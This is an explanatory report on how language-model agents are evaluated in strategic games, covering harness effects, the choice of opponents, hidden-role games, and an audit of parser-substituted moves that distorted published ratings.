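# Evaluating Language Model Agents in Strategic Games: Win Rates and the Study of Failures

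## Strategic games as tests, and the two kinds of evidence they give

Researchers test language models by having them play games such as chess, poker, Werewolf and Diplomacy against other models, specialised programs or people, and they record what happens. These games are strategic in the game theorist's sense, meaning that each player's best action depends on what the others do. Unlike a fixed list of exam questions, a game gets harder as the opponents improve. Its rules also determine who won.

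An evaluator can use such matches to compute a number, such as the share of games won, or read individual games to see how a model won or lost. The two kinds of evidence support different conclusions. Both depend on basic facts about how a text-producing program plays a game.

### The agent, the harness and a single turn

A language model takes in text and produces text, so evaluators connect it to the game with software called a harness. The harness consists of the prompts, any memory or tools, and the parser that turns the model's text into a move. The agent is the model together with its harness.

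In chess on Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play each other, for example, a game program holds the true position. On each turn, the harness writes out the position in Forsyth-Edwards Notation, a standard one-line code for where every piece stands and whose turn it is, adds the moves so far, and asks the model for one move. The prompt leaves out the list of legal moves, so the model has to work out what the rules allow (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *Game Arena*). The model ends its reply with something like "Final Answer: Nf3", meaning knight to f3.

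Next the parser looks for the move in the reply. In the code repository for Google DeepMind's *Game Arena*, the parser is either a set of string-matching rules or a second language model, and it tolerates sloppy notation. If the reply is ambiguous, for example because two knights could reach f3, the parser picks one of the candidates at random. If the move is illegal, the harness sends the model an error message that gives no reason and prompts it again. The model loses the game after a fourth failed attempt. The penalty is lighter in poker, where a second illegal action in a row counts as a check, or as a fold if there is a bet to answer. In Werewolf, a player forfeits the turn if the parser repeatedly cannot read its replies.

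In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) report that illegal moves accounted for 78 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in a Game Arena chess competition. They then had the same model write code that checks whether a proposed move is legal, and added that code to the harness. Without any retraining, the improved agent won 56.3 percent of its matches across 16 two-player games against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which played without a checker and won 38.2 percent. A win rate therefore measures the whole agent, including its harness, and can mislead anyone who reads it as a property of the model alone.

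### Information, payoffs and equilibrium

In a game of perfect information, such as chess, every player can see the whole state of play. In a game of hidden information, such as poker, each player knows something the others don't. Luck is a separate matter. The dice game Pig hides nothing, but a player who rolls a 1 loses the points from that turn. (Some benchmark papers write "complete information" for what this report calls perfect information. Game theorists usually keep "complete" for games whose rules and payoffs everyone knows, which would include poker.)

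A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose to stay silent or to testify. In one common version, both serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years.

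A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win earns 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*, then rock earns *s* − *p* on average, paper earns *r* − *s*, and scissors earns *p* − *r*. If the opponent plays each a third of the time, all three choices earn zero on average. When both players do this, neither can gain by switching, so they are in equilibrium. If the opponent instead plays rock half the time and the other two a quarter each, paper earns 1/2 − 1/4, or a quarter of a point per round. Paper is then the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against that opponent, and the quarter-point it earns is the opponent's exploitability.

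In rock-paper-scissors, a player who follows the equilibrium strategy of choosing each move equally often will average zero points against any opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, always playing paper earns a point every round. In a tournament full of weak players, an agent that looks for and exploits their habits can therefore finish well ahead of one that sticks to the equilibrium strategy. Game Arena's poker prompt instructs models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's tendencies.

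This safety guarantee holds for two-player zero-sum games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to testify, which leaves both worse off than if they had kept quiet. With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy may do badly if the others don't follow the same equilibrium.

### The rules of three games

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em is a two-player form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each stage, and they may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. The hand ends when a player folds, or after the last round of betting, when the better five-card hand wins the pot.

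The version of Werewolf most used for language models has eight players with secret roles. Two are werewolves, who know each other, and the other six, including a Seer and a Doctor, are on the villagers' side. Each night, the werewolves pick a victim, the Doctor picks someone to protect, and the Seer learns one player's role. Each day, the remaining players argue and then vote on whom to remove. The villagers' side wins once both werewolves are gone, and the werewolves win once there are as many of them as other players left.

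In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in public or in private, then write secret orders that all take effect at once. Their promises are not binding. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centres, which is very hard to do without allies.

### From game programs to Kaggle Game Arena

Researchers have used games to test machine intelligence for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo followed in Go, Libratus and Pluribus beat professionals at poker, and in 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played Diplomacy at a human level. Developers built or trained each of these systems for the game it played. A general language model has no such preparation, so its performance is evidence of something different.

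Early test suites for language models combined many small games. *GTBENCH* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used ten: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Breakthrough (a race across a board), Nim, Pig, Liar's Dice, a three-card form of poker, a sealed-bid auction, a negotiation over goods, and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In most of these games, the models played against a conventional search program that chose each move by simulating 1,000 continuations. They also played against each other and against an opponent that moved at random. Each pairing played 50 matches, and each side went first in half of them.

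Duan and colleagues scored each side by subtracting the other side's points from its own and dividing by the total, so 1 means winning everything and −1 means losing everything. An agent that wins 30 of 50 matches and loses 20 scores 0.2. They counted only matches in which every move was legal and replayed the rest. Game Arena chess counts persistent illegal moves as a loss, so an agent that often makes illegal moves would look better under Duan and colleagues' system than in Game Arena.

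Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, opened Game Arena with Google DeepMind in August 2025. The opening event was a chess exhibition on August 5–7 between eight models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories (*Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*). OpenAI's o3 won (*AI models chess rating list published*, Chessdom). Game Arena bases its ranking on all-play-all matches, not on this knockout exhibition. It added Werewolf and poker in February 2026. That September, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues published results for models from February, covering 40 chess games and 20,000 poker hands for each pair of models, and about 31,500 games of Werewolf. Werewolf has its own rating, meant to separate a model's skill from the luck of the role it is assigned.

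Google's launch announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, argues that models may have memorised the answers to ordinary benchmarks and that human judges are subjective, whereas games have clear outcomes and opponents that get tougher. It claims that models' play gives "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence". Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, adds that Werewolf tests the communication and negotiation that AI assistants need at work, and lets researchers study deception where it does no harm. Kelly also says that poker tests how models handle risk.

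Some of this is easy to accept, since the rules of chess define checkmate and nobody has to judge it. The claim about memory is harder to assess, because chess has an enormous published literature and the models all tended to play the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. When the organisers started games from 20 different openings instead, the ranking stayed much the same, which gives their claim some support.

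The claim about general intelligence has the least behind it. Gemini 3 Pro came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, where it lost chips overall; GPT-5.2 came first in poker and fourth in chess. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues themselves conclude that strength is not consistent across games. (Google DeepMind also enters its own models in a contest it helped to build, though it has published the harness and the game records for others to check.)

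Researchers also disagree about which games belong in a test of reasoning. Duan and colleagues left out Werewolf and similar games because a model that talks well might succeed at them without reasoning well. Kelly considers the talk part of what the game should measure. An evaluator who reports a Werewolf score as a reasoning score has to answer Duan and colleagues' objection.

### Scores and transcripts

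Aggregate outcomes summarize many games in a single number, such as a win rate, an average payoff, or a rating, which estimates a player's strength from results among many players. They are quick to compute after the games are played, and with enough games an evaluator can estimate how much of a difference might be luck.

The other kind of evidence comes from transcripts, the full records of games, including prompts, messages, moves and any reasoning the model's provider makes visible. Readers search them for failure cases, which are games or single decisions that contain an identifiable error, whether or not the agent lost.

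GTBench has both. Against the search program, in the four board and counting games without luck or hidden information, every language model agent scored −1. A score at the very bottom of the scale can't distinguish one losing agent from another, or suggest what to fix. So Duan and colleagues went through 157 turns by GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, and sorted its mistakes. In 45 percent the plan was reasonable but the move didn't carry it out. In 33 percent the agent missed an immediate win or loss. Overconfidence made up 16 percent, and misreading the board and faulty arithmetic about 10 percent each. (The shares add up to more than 100, so some mistakes must carry two labels.)

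One of their examples comes from tic-tac-toe. The opponent had two marks in the middle column and the third square was free, so the agent had to block. Instead, it wrote about a line of its own that it might complete on the next turn, and played in the corner.

A case like that is more concrete than −1. But the percentages describe one model in a small sample of turns, and they don't show how often each kind of mistake led to a loss. An agent may make the same mistakes in games it wins, and a reader who examines only the lost games will miss them.

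Readers of transcripts can also be too quick to explain a result. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) ran a ten-game match between Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, which Gemini won, doing especially well as a villager. Because win rates don't show which skills produced them, the researchers also read the logs. GPT-4 wrote longer and more formal speeches, which other players sometimes found suspicious. As a werewolf it also spoke more often than Gemini, 3.13 times a round against 1.75, which gave the villagers more statements to judge it by. Either habit could have hurt GPT-4, but ten games are too few to tell which did, or whether the result was mostly luck.

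### What an evaluator may want to know

"How good is this agent at poker?" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

- **How strong is it against a given field?** Win rates, payoffs and ratings answer this, for that field only. In the Game Arena poker matches GPT-5.2 won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). But GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, about two thirds of everything the losing models lost between them. Without that one weak player, the winners' figures would look quite different.
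- **How far is it from perfect play?** This takes a standard from outside the field. Tic-tac-toe has a known solution. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had the chess program Stockfish evaluate the positions, and found the models roughly level in the opening and drifting apart in the middle game.
- **What beats it?** An agent can lead a table of language models and still have a weakness that no opponent in the table happened to attack. Somebody has to go looking for it.
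- **How does it play?** GPT-5.2 chose to put chips in the pot in 96 percent of its poker hands, Gemini 3 Pro in 55 percent. Counts like these describe a style, and it takes the transcripts to see what the agent was trying to do.
- **What would it do elsewhere?** That could mean another game, or no game at all. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested its own ranking of models on games held out from the benchmark, and against LMArena, a general ranking built on people's votes between chatbot answers. Across eleven models the rank correlation with LMArena was 0.75, and all but one of the held-out sets of games agreed with the benchmark more closely than that. Skill at these games seems to carry over to other games, and to overlap with general ability without being the same thing. Neither comparison covers what a model does when it isn't playing.

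## Choosing the claim, the game and the opponents

Saying that a model is good at StarCraft can mean at least two things. *StarCraft: Brood War* is a 1998 strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. In the benchmark Brood War Bench, language model agents play the game directly, sending commands as it runs. In StarSkirmish, each model has an hour to write a C++ program that then plays the game. Brood War Bench rewards quick decisions, while StarSkirmish rewards coding and testing, so a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

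Fixing the claim before choosing the game narrows the choice of game and opponents. It also prevents the evaluator from waiting for the result and then choosing whichever interpretation flatters the agent. A usable claim might be "with this harness, model A scores at least half the points against chess engine B at level 5", because it is clear what result would refute it, whereas no set of matches could refute "model A is a strong strategic thinker".

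### Strength relative to a field

Swerdlow, in *Brood War Bench*, reports 171 matches between agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The top agent, Codex Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, won all 18 of its games. (With 18 games per agent, 171 matches is what 19 agents need to meet each other once, so the perfect record rests on a single game against each rival. Some of those rivals were the same model at a different setting.)

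Yet Swerdlow writes that "None of the models played beyond a beginner level". A beginner using a photon rush, an early attack with cannons built beside the opponent's base, would supposedly have won every game. Nobody played those games, so this is a judgement from watching the matches, but the agents' play supports it. Agents sent soldiers into defended bases one or two at a time. One agent built on Grok 4.6 issued six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never produced a fighting unit.

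The opponents' weakness also affected which tactics worked. Codex often sent a lone worker across the map to harass the other base, and this worked surprisingly well because opponents would spend dozens of seconds thinking about the worker and doing nothing else. A player who dealt with the worker promptly would have lost little.

A win rate such as 18 out of 18 measures relative strength, which is how well an agent does against the opponents it met. Absolute strength is how the agent compares with a standard outside that group, such as perfect play or a program of known ability. Relative strength can change even when the agent doesn't. If an agent beats weak opponents 90 percent of the time and strong ones 30 percent, it wins 60 percent of its games against equal numbers of each. If three quarters of its opponents are weak, it wins 75 percent.

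In the first version of StarSkirmish, 62 programs all played each other, 50 of them written by language models, and McPheeters fitted ratings to the results (*StarSkirmish Bench*, September 2026). *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026) replaced the ratings with a plain win rate against a fixed roster of 13 programs, made up of ten competitive ones written by people and three simple demonstration bots. The models' programs no longer play each other.

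GPT-6 Astra came first in the October version, clearly ahead of the next model. Its bots won 7 percent of their games against the three top human-written programs, or about 19 of 270 games based on the published schedule.

McPheeters points out that with a fixed roster, a new model can be scored without replaying anyone else's games, and scores from different years stay comparable. But models may practise against the roster's 13 programs during their hour, and the number of practice games a model played against the seven strongest was the best predictor of its score. A high score therefore shows that a model can prepare for opponents it knows, but leaves open how its program would do against an unfamiliar one.

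The change of opponents may also have affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 tied with GPT-6 Astra for first place in September and was in a three-way tie for third in October. But McPheeters changed the harnesses and reasoning settings at the same time, so the new scoring may have contributed little to the drop.

### What a win shows against each kind of opponent

An opponent that picks legal moves at random is the simplest test. Beating it shows mainly that the agent can follow the rules and finish a game. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) used this opponent to screen models, with 30 games per model. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7 percent of these games on average, and 71.9 percent of their games ended because they failed to follow instructions.

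Even at this level, the harness greatly affects the score. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, scored 73.3 percent when it had to request the board and the list of legal moves through tools. It scored 96.7 percent when the prompt supplied both, though neither score is much evidence of how well it plays chess.

A model that wins every game against a weak opponent can lose every game against a stronger one. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. Each model won all ten games against random play but lost all ten against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that in this test tried out 5,000 continuations before every move. On average, the models made about ten moves before losing.

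Quoting either result alone would be misleading, and ten games is a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval for the win rate is 72 to 100 percent against random play and 0 to 28 percent against tree search. An agent that wins a quarter of its games on average would still lose ten in a row about once in 18 tries. The results show that the search program is much stronger than these models, but not which of the three models is best.

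Rada and Lisý also used Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several piles. Their piles held 1, 3, 5 and 7 objects. In binary these numbers are 001, 011, 101 and 111, and every column contains an even number of ones. From such a position, whoever moves first loses against perfect play. Each model moved first in half of its 100 games, so it could win at most 50 against a perfect opponent.

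| Wins in 100 games of Nim | Random play | Tree search | Perfect play |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 96 | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 88 | 68 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A reader who didn't know the theory might take 50 wins for a mediocre result. The choice of opponent also determines which differences between agents show up. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished one game apart against the perfect player and 32 apart against tree search. An agent can't recover from a lost position against the perfect player, but the search program, limited to 1,000 continuations in Nim, makes mistakes that a better agent can exploit. The same kind of program won every game of Connect Four, so "beats tree search" means little without the game and the number of continuations.

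An agent can have particular trouble with one style of play, and testing it against a single weak baseline may not reveal this. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) describes a newly designed strategy game with several simple programs as players. An agent called gemini-decision lost all 50 of its games to the one that follows fixed rules. Against another, which looks ahead before moving, it won 11, lost 38 and drew one. Yet a stronger search program beat those two opponents about equally often, in 95 and 89 percent of games. None of these programs needed more than 61 milliseconds per decision, so there is little reason to leave them out of an evaluation.

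For chess, engines with adjustable strength provide opponents at many levels. Kolasani and colleagues first tested models against a random player, then moved the better ones on to an engine called Dragon 1. Its lowest level has an Elo rating (a number for playing strength) of about 250 on chess.com's scale, and each further level adds 125. Counting draws as half, o3 at low effort scored 71.9 percent against level 5 and 3.0 percent against level 10. Kolasani and colleagues estimated o3's rating at about 758, compared with 611 for the average chess.com user and −122 for the random player.

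The most informative levels are those where the agent wins some games and loses others. However, o3's rating of 758 matches its results only loosely. A player with that rating should score about half against level 5, which is rated 750, but o3 did much better. The levels' ratings also come from games on chess.com, and an engine set to play badly may make different mistakes from a weak human.

Fixed opponents make it clear when a finding is out of date. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and that some lost to an opponent that played random moves. But Saplin had already noted in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* in September 2025 that GPT-5 could beat an average chess.com player. The best models of late 2026 play well above Maia-1100's level.

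Other language models are the most convenient opponents for someone choosing between models, because they're available for every game that has a text interface. But if the models share a weakness, as the slow-thinking models did in Brood War, none of them will exploit it in matches against each other.

People are the right opponents for a claim about beating people, provided the evaluator reports which people played, how experienced they were and whether they had time to learn the agent's habits. An easier method is to have people and models play the same programs. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) makes this comparison in repeated play. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against the simpler programs, but less often than the best possible strategy would have. They probably led because they spotted patterns sooner. Once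 their play had stabilized, the people and the stronger models won at similar rates, so a longer match would have shrunk the models' lead.

### Familiar games and new ones

Well-known games have strong programs and human ratings to compare against, but they also carry a risk of memorisation. Evaluators can test for it by disguising the game, as Rada and Lisý did with tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals each add up to 15. A harder version adds 5 to every number and raises the target to 30.

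Most models played about as well as before, though GPT-5 nano's share of optimal moves fell from 88 to about 79 percent in the harder version. But the models often worked out what the game was, and could then have used whatever they remembered about it. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results are better evidence. It named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the harder version and still chose an optimal move 99 percent of the time, although it may have recognised the game more often without mentioning it. This counts against simple recall of board positions as the whole explanation, at least for tic-tac-toe. The result may not carry over to chess, which has far more to memorise.

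The other approach is to use games that didn't exist when the model was trained, like the generated ones in *GENSTRAT*. But nobody knows what good play looks like in these games, so the evaluator has to build the whole range of opponents, from random to strong, and check that skill makes a difference. In *Legal Is Not Good*, the search program's lopsided wins over the simpler players show that it does.

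### Single rounds, repeated play and larger tables

In the Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, testifying is always the better choice in a single round. Over ten rounds, the better choice depends on the opponent. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that stays silent in the first round and then copies whatever the other player did last. An agent that always testifies against it goes free once and then serves two years for each of the nine remaining rounds, 18 in all. An agent that always stays silent serves ten. Against an opponent who always testifies, an agent serves 30 years if it always stays silent and 20 if it always testifies. We therefore can't call an agent "good at the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma" without saying whom it is playing.

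*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes games of five to twenty rounds against fixed strategies like these, copies of the same model, and models from other companies. Its main result, stated in the title, is a reason not to use a competitive game to support a claim about cooperation. Repeated games test adaptation only if the agent can see what happened earlier. A poker agent that starts each hand with no memory of earlier hands can't learn an opponent's habits, even over 20,000 hands.

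In a game with more than two players, an agent's result depends on how the others treat each other. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams in four games. In the final stage, errors such as invalid moves occurred in 50.3 percent of the games of Secret Mafia, a six-player relative of Werewolf. They occurred in 8.5 percent of the games of Colonel Blotto, a two-player contest over how to distribute troops, and in none of the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma games. The organisers concluded that an agent could place high in Secret Mafia as much by surviving other players' errors as by skill. The competition's two divisions also produced different rankings in that game, partly because their agents met different pools of opponents. The organisers have since released a fixed pool of low-error agents so that new agents can all face the same opponents.

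The scoring rule can change the game too. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in *MINDGAMES*, whoever has the highest total gets +1 and everyone else gets −1. An agent that finishes one point behind the leader gets the same −1 as one that finishes far behind. A win rate under this rule is a poor measure of how many points an agent earned or whether it helped the others.

### Doubts about hidden-role games

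Arguably, games like Werewolf and Mafia leave little room for deception, though they look like natural tests of it. In a version with no Seer or Doctor, mafia who would be caught by their suspicious talk could instead talk exactly as villagers do, and villagers who would be misled by talk could ignore it and vote at random. Since either side can make conversation worthless, games between excellent players should come down largely to chance.

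Theory supports this for the game without special roles. The mathematical study *Mafia* derives a randomised strategy that is optimal when there are no detectives. It also proves that adding a single detective greatly changes the game, so that the two sides have comparable chances only if the mafia make up a fixed fraction of all players. The versions used for language models usually include such a role. The critic who made the argument about talk knows this, and thinks special roles turn the game into a guessing contest over when the detective should speak and whom the doctor should protect.

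The same critic tried One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short variant in which roles can change hands during the night. In the baseline, Gemini 3 Flash played every seat. The critic then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later Claude Opus 4.6, play the werewolves, keeping the night's events the same. Neither change made a significant difference over 100 games. The stronger models turned some losses into wins and about as many wins into losses. This is a warning for anyone planning to rank models by such games, though 100 games could easily miss an advantage of several percentage points. We also can't tell from this result whether the stronger models played no better or played better without winning more often.

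Other evidence suggests that there is skill to measure, at least among players far from perfect. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) studied Secret Hitler, in which a hidden minority tries to take over a government. A rule-based program's votes matched those of expert human players 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, an older model. Kelly reports that models in Game Arena's Werewolf notice when a player's votes contradict their public claims, and use this to win over teammates. Neither finding shows that better reasoning leads to more wins, however, and arbitrary habits can interfere. In early tests described in *carrot parsnip a social deduction game for llm evals*, models tended to suspect whoever spoke last in the first round, reasoning that this player hadn't spoken yet.

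Hidden-role games seem better suited to studying how agents lie and argue than to ranking them by wins. An evaluator who wants a ranking should first put a clearly weaker player and a clearly stronger one in the same seats and check whether the win rate changes. Rating each role separately also helps. *Among Us* (2025), a test based on the video game of that name, has one rating for deceiving and another for detecting deception.

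### What to write down before the first match

Some of these decisions look like details until the results come in, when it becomes tempting to settle them in the agent's favour. A dated plan should contain:

- The claim in one sentence, with the result that would count against it.
- The exact model, reasoning setting and harness, including what the agent remembers from one game to the next.
- The rules, the scoring of draws and illegal moves, and the score a perfect player would get. For a repeated game, add the number of rounds and whether the players know it.
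- The opponents and their settings, such as an engine's level or the number of continuations it searches. Unless the claim is only about a particular field, at least one opponent should be a fixed program that the agent is likely to beat and one a program it is likely to lose to. The plan should also say whether the agent may practise against them.
- How often the agent plays each side or role, and who fills the other seats.
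- The number of games, chosen from the smallest difference that would matter. Where the agent builds something before it plays, the number of separate attempts counts as well: in StarSkirmish, the best and worst of Gemini 4 Argon's five programs were 18 points apart.
- The conditions for replaying or excluding a game, and for stopping early.

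## Running the matches and checking that the recorded moves are the model's own

After the matches, an evaluator usually works from a table with one row per move, listing the game, the round, the player and the action. A row looks the same whether the model chose the action or the harness supplied it because the model's reply was blank. If the harness supplied many of the actions, the win rates depend on the harness's choices as much as the models'.

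A recorded move is valid if it matches the one in the model's own reply. Checking this requires the raw replies, so an evaluator who saves only the moves and scores can't do it later.

### How a harness comes to choose moves

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a reply. Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning can count towards the cap even when the provider hides it. If the reasoning uses too many tokens, the visible answer is cut off or never starts. Other replies are complete but use the wrong format or name an illegal move. In all these cases, the harness has to prompt the model again, end the game, or choose a move itself.

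In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a test of two open models on a card game with chance and hidden cards, the harness played a random legal move in such cases and counted how often it did so. Gemma-4-31B needed this in 21 of 135,319 decisions, and Qwen3-30B never did. Qwen3-30B scored exactly 50 percent against a player that moved at random, which is also what it would score if the harness had replaced all its moves with random ones. Since the count was zero, the weak play was the model's own.

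*GENSTRAT* has a similar log for its twelve models. Random substitutes made up at most 0.33 percent of any model's moves, and seven models had none. The researchers also found a bug that could replace a legal answer with a random move, and a fault in how one session displayed the rules. They reran 45 of the affected matches and excluded 21. They couldn't rerun another 58 and kept them in the data, but dropping them changed no rating by more than about 0.01 chips per game.

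Weaker models can choose illegal moves far more often. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test on positions from the dice game Ludo, Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40 percent of the time, which makes its strategy hard to interpret. Qwen-Plus chose illegal moves only 4 percent of the time overall, but 43 percent of the time when the roll would carry a piece past the finish. A low average can therefore hide frequent illegal moves in particular kinds of positions.

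### An audit of 1,855 games

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how substituted moves can affect a study, based on the researchers' own. They rechecked the transcripts behind their first release and withdrew much of it. In that study, seven models played 1,855 games of five kinds, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply.

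One of the five, Strategic Claim, is a ten-round bluffing game. In each round, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points, and in a tie both earn 1. A player who catches a bluff earns 4 points, and the bluffer loses 4. A player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points, and the honest player earns 2.

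When a reply was empty, the parser recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, and the results did not mark the substitution. This happened in 1,274 of Kimi K2 Thinking's 1,280 rows and 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's. Both models had used up their allowance on hidden reasoning.

The move substituted for a missing answer differed by game. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an empty reply counted as a defection (testifying), and 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 rows are defections of this kind. In a sealed-bid auction, the parser bid half of what the item was worth to the player. That is also the equilibrium bid, so a model that wasn't answering looked like an excellent bidder. In a game where two players try to arrive at the same word, the parser took words from unfinished reasoning, and "word" became the second most common recorded match.

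Counting empty replies would have missed some of the moves that the parser overwrote. In Text-Dixit, a player gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident a partner will be in guessing the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies were never empty, but many broke off early, and the parser replaced 62.5 percent of its moves with constants. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore compared each recorded action with the one they could recover from the raw reply.

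| Valid moves, percent | Strategic Claim | Prisoner's Dilemma | Text-Dixit | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 99.0 | 76.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.5 | 77.4 | 35.3 | did not play |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.5 | 21.7 | 14.0 | 11.4 |

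Checking a model in only one game isn't enough. GPT-5-mini's row shows that, under the same token limit, almost all of its moves were valid in the Prisoner's Dilemma but very few were in Strategic Claim.

#### Ratings earned against absent opponents

Pechon-Elkins and Chun rated the models with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates strength from match results. In Strategic Claim, the five models that mostly answered scored 82 to 100 percent against the two that mostly didn't, but only 35 to 66 percent against each other. The wins against those two raised the five models' ratings by 43 points (Gemini 2.5) to 176 points (GPT-4o-mini).

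Part of this increase is bookkeeping. The published ratings average 1,500 both before and after the correction, so including two very weak players pushes everyone else up, here by about 135 points on average. A shift shared by all the models changes no prediction about who would beat whom. The real damage was to the gaps between them. Gemini 2.0 stood 44 points above Gemini 2.5 in the original records and 62 points below it once the invalid games were gone. (The typical uncertainty of a rating in this study is about 40 points, so even the corrected order of those two is unsettled.)

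In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the substitute moves had the opposite effect. A model that defected against a cooperator earned 5 points a round while the cooperator earned 0, so Kimi K2's automatic defections beat six mostly cooperative opponents. None of them won a game against it. This lowered the other models' ratings by 116 to 144 points, but their order barely changed because the drops were nearly equal.

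#### An equilibrium that wasn't there

Because of two separate errors, the first release also reported that the models' bluffing in Strategic Claim settled within 4 percent of an equilibrium rate of 0.340. This rate covers only rounds in which a player holds 1, 2 or 3, the hands most worth bluffing with.

The target came from payoffs that the game didn't use. Pechon-Elkins and Chun then solved the game using its actual payoffs. In the equilibrium, a player holding 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding 2 claims 3 or 4, and a player holding any other number claims it truthfully. A claim of 6 then comes from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and from an honest 6 with probability 1/6, so one in three such claims is a bluff. Challenging a claim of 6 gains 4 points a third of the time and loses 2 points otherwise, which averages zero, so the opponent has no reason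 to prefer challenging or not challenging.

In this equilibrium, players bluff with two of the three low numbers, so the rate to compare with the models' is 2/3. The rate across all six numbers is 1/3, which is close to 0.340 but also counts the three higher numbers.

The substituted moves then lowered the recorded bluffing rate to the false target. In rounds 9 and 10, models bluffed in 51.5 percent of the 538 low-number decisions that had a real reply, or about 277 times. Adding the 268 decisions with an empty reply, which the parser always recorded as honest, lowers the rate to 277 out of 806, or 34.4 percent. Among real replies, the rates over successive pairs of rounds were 57, 64, 60, 48 and 52 percent, and did not move steadily toward any value.

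#### What the correction withdrew

Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77 to 5 percent over the 15 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma because the model ran out of tokens more and more often. This decline was wrongly described in the first release as "strategic defection timing". Running out of tokens also explained most of the apparent decline in cooperation across all models, to 76 percent. Among real replies, cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent.

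Another headline result was a correlation of −0.95 between skill at Text-Dixit and skill at Strategic Claim, which suggested that models good at understanding partners were bad at outwitting opponents. A better rating method weakened it to −0.81. Restricting the analysis to valid data left four models and a correlation of −0.36, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to +0.85. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the smallest p-value the test could give was 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data can neither establish nor refute the trade-off.

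They also withdrew a division of the models into three strategic types and a comparison with the auction. The comparison was meant to show that the other games measured more than general competence, but they couldn't reproduce it from the transcripts at all.

Bluff rates in Strategic Claim still differed widely among the models with usable data, from 10.9 to 73.2 percent. But a fixed bluff rate for each model predicted its later decisions at least as well as any game-theoretic explanation tested. This is evidence that the models have different habits, and it gives little support to the idea that they were calculating when to bluff.

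Removing invalid moves only partly fixes the data. The decisions a model finishes within the token limit may be easier than the others, so we can't assume that the 14 percent of GPT-5-mini's moves that were valid represent the rest. The results also depend on the cutoff. The audit kept a model's rating for a game if at least half its moves were valid, and a looser rule changed one correlation from +0.04 to −0.39. Rerunning the matches with more tokens would give better evidence. The original data cost only about $80 to collect, but the providers have since retired two of the seven models.

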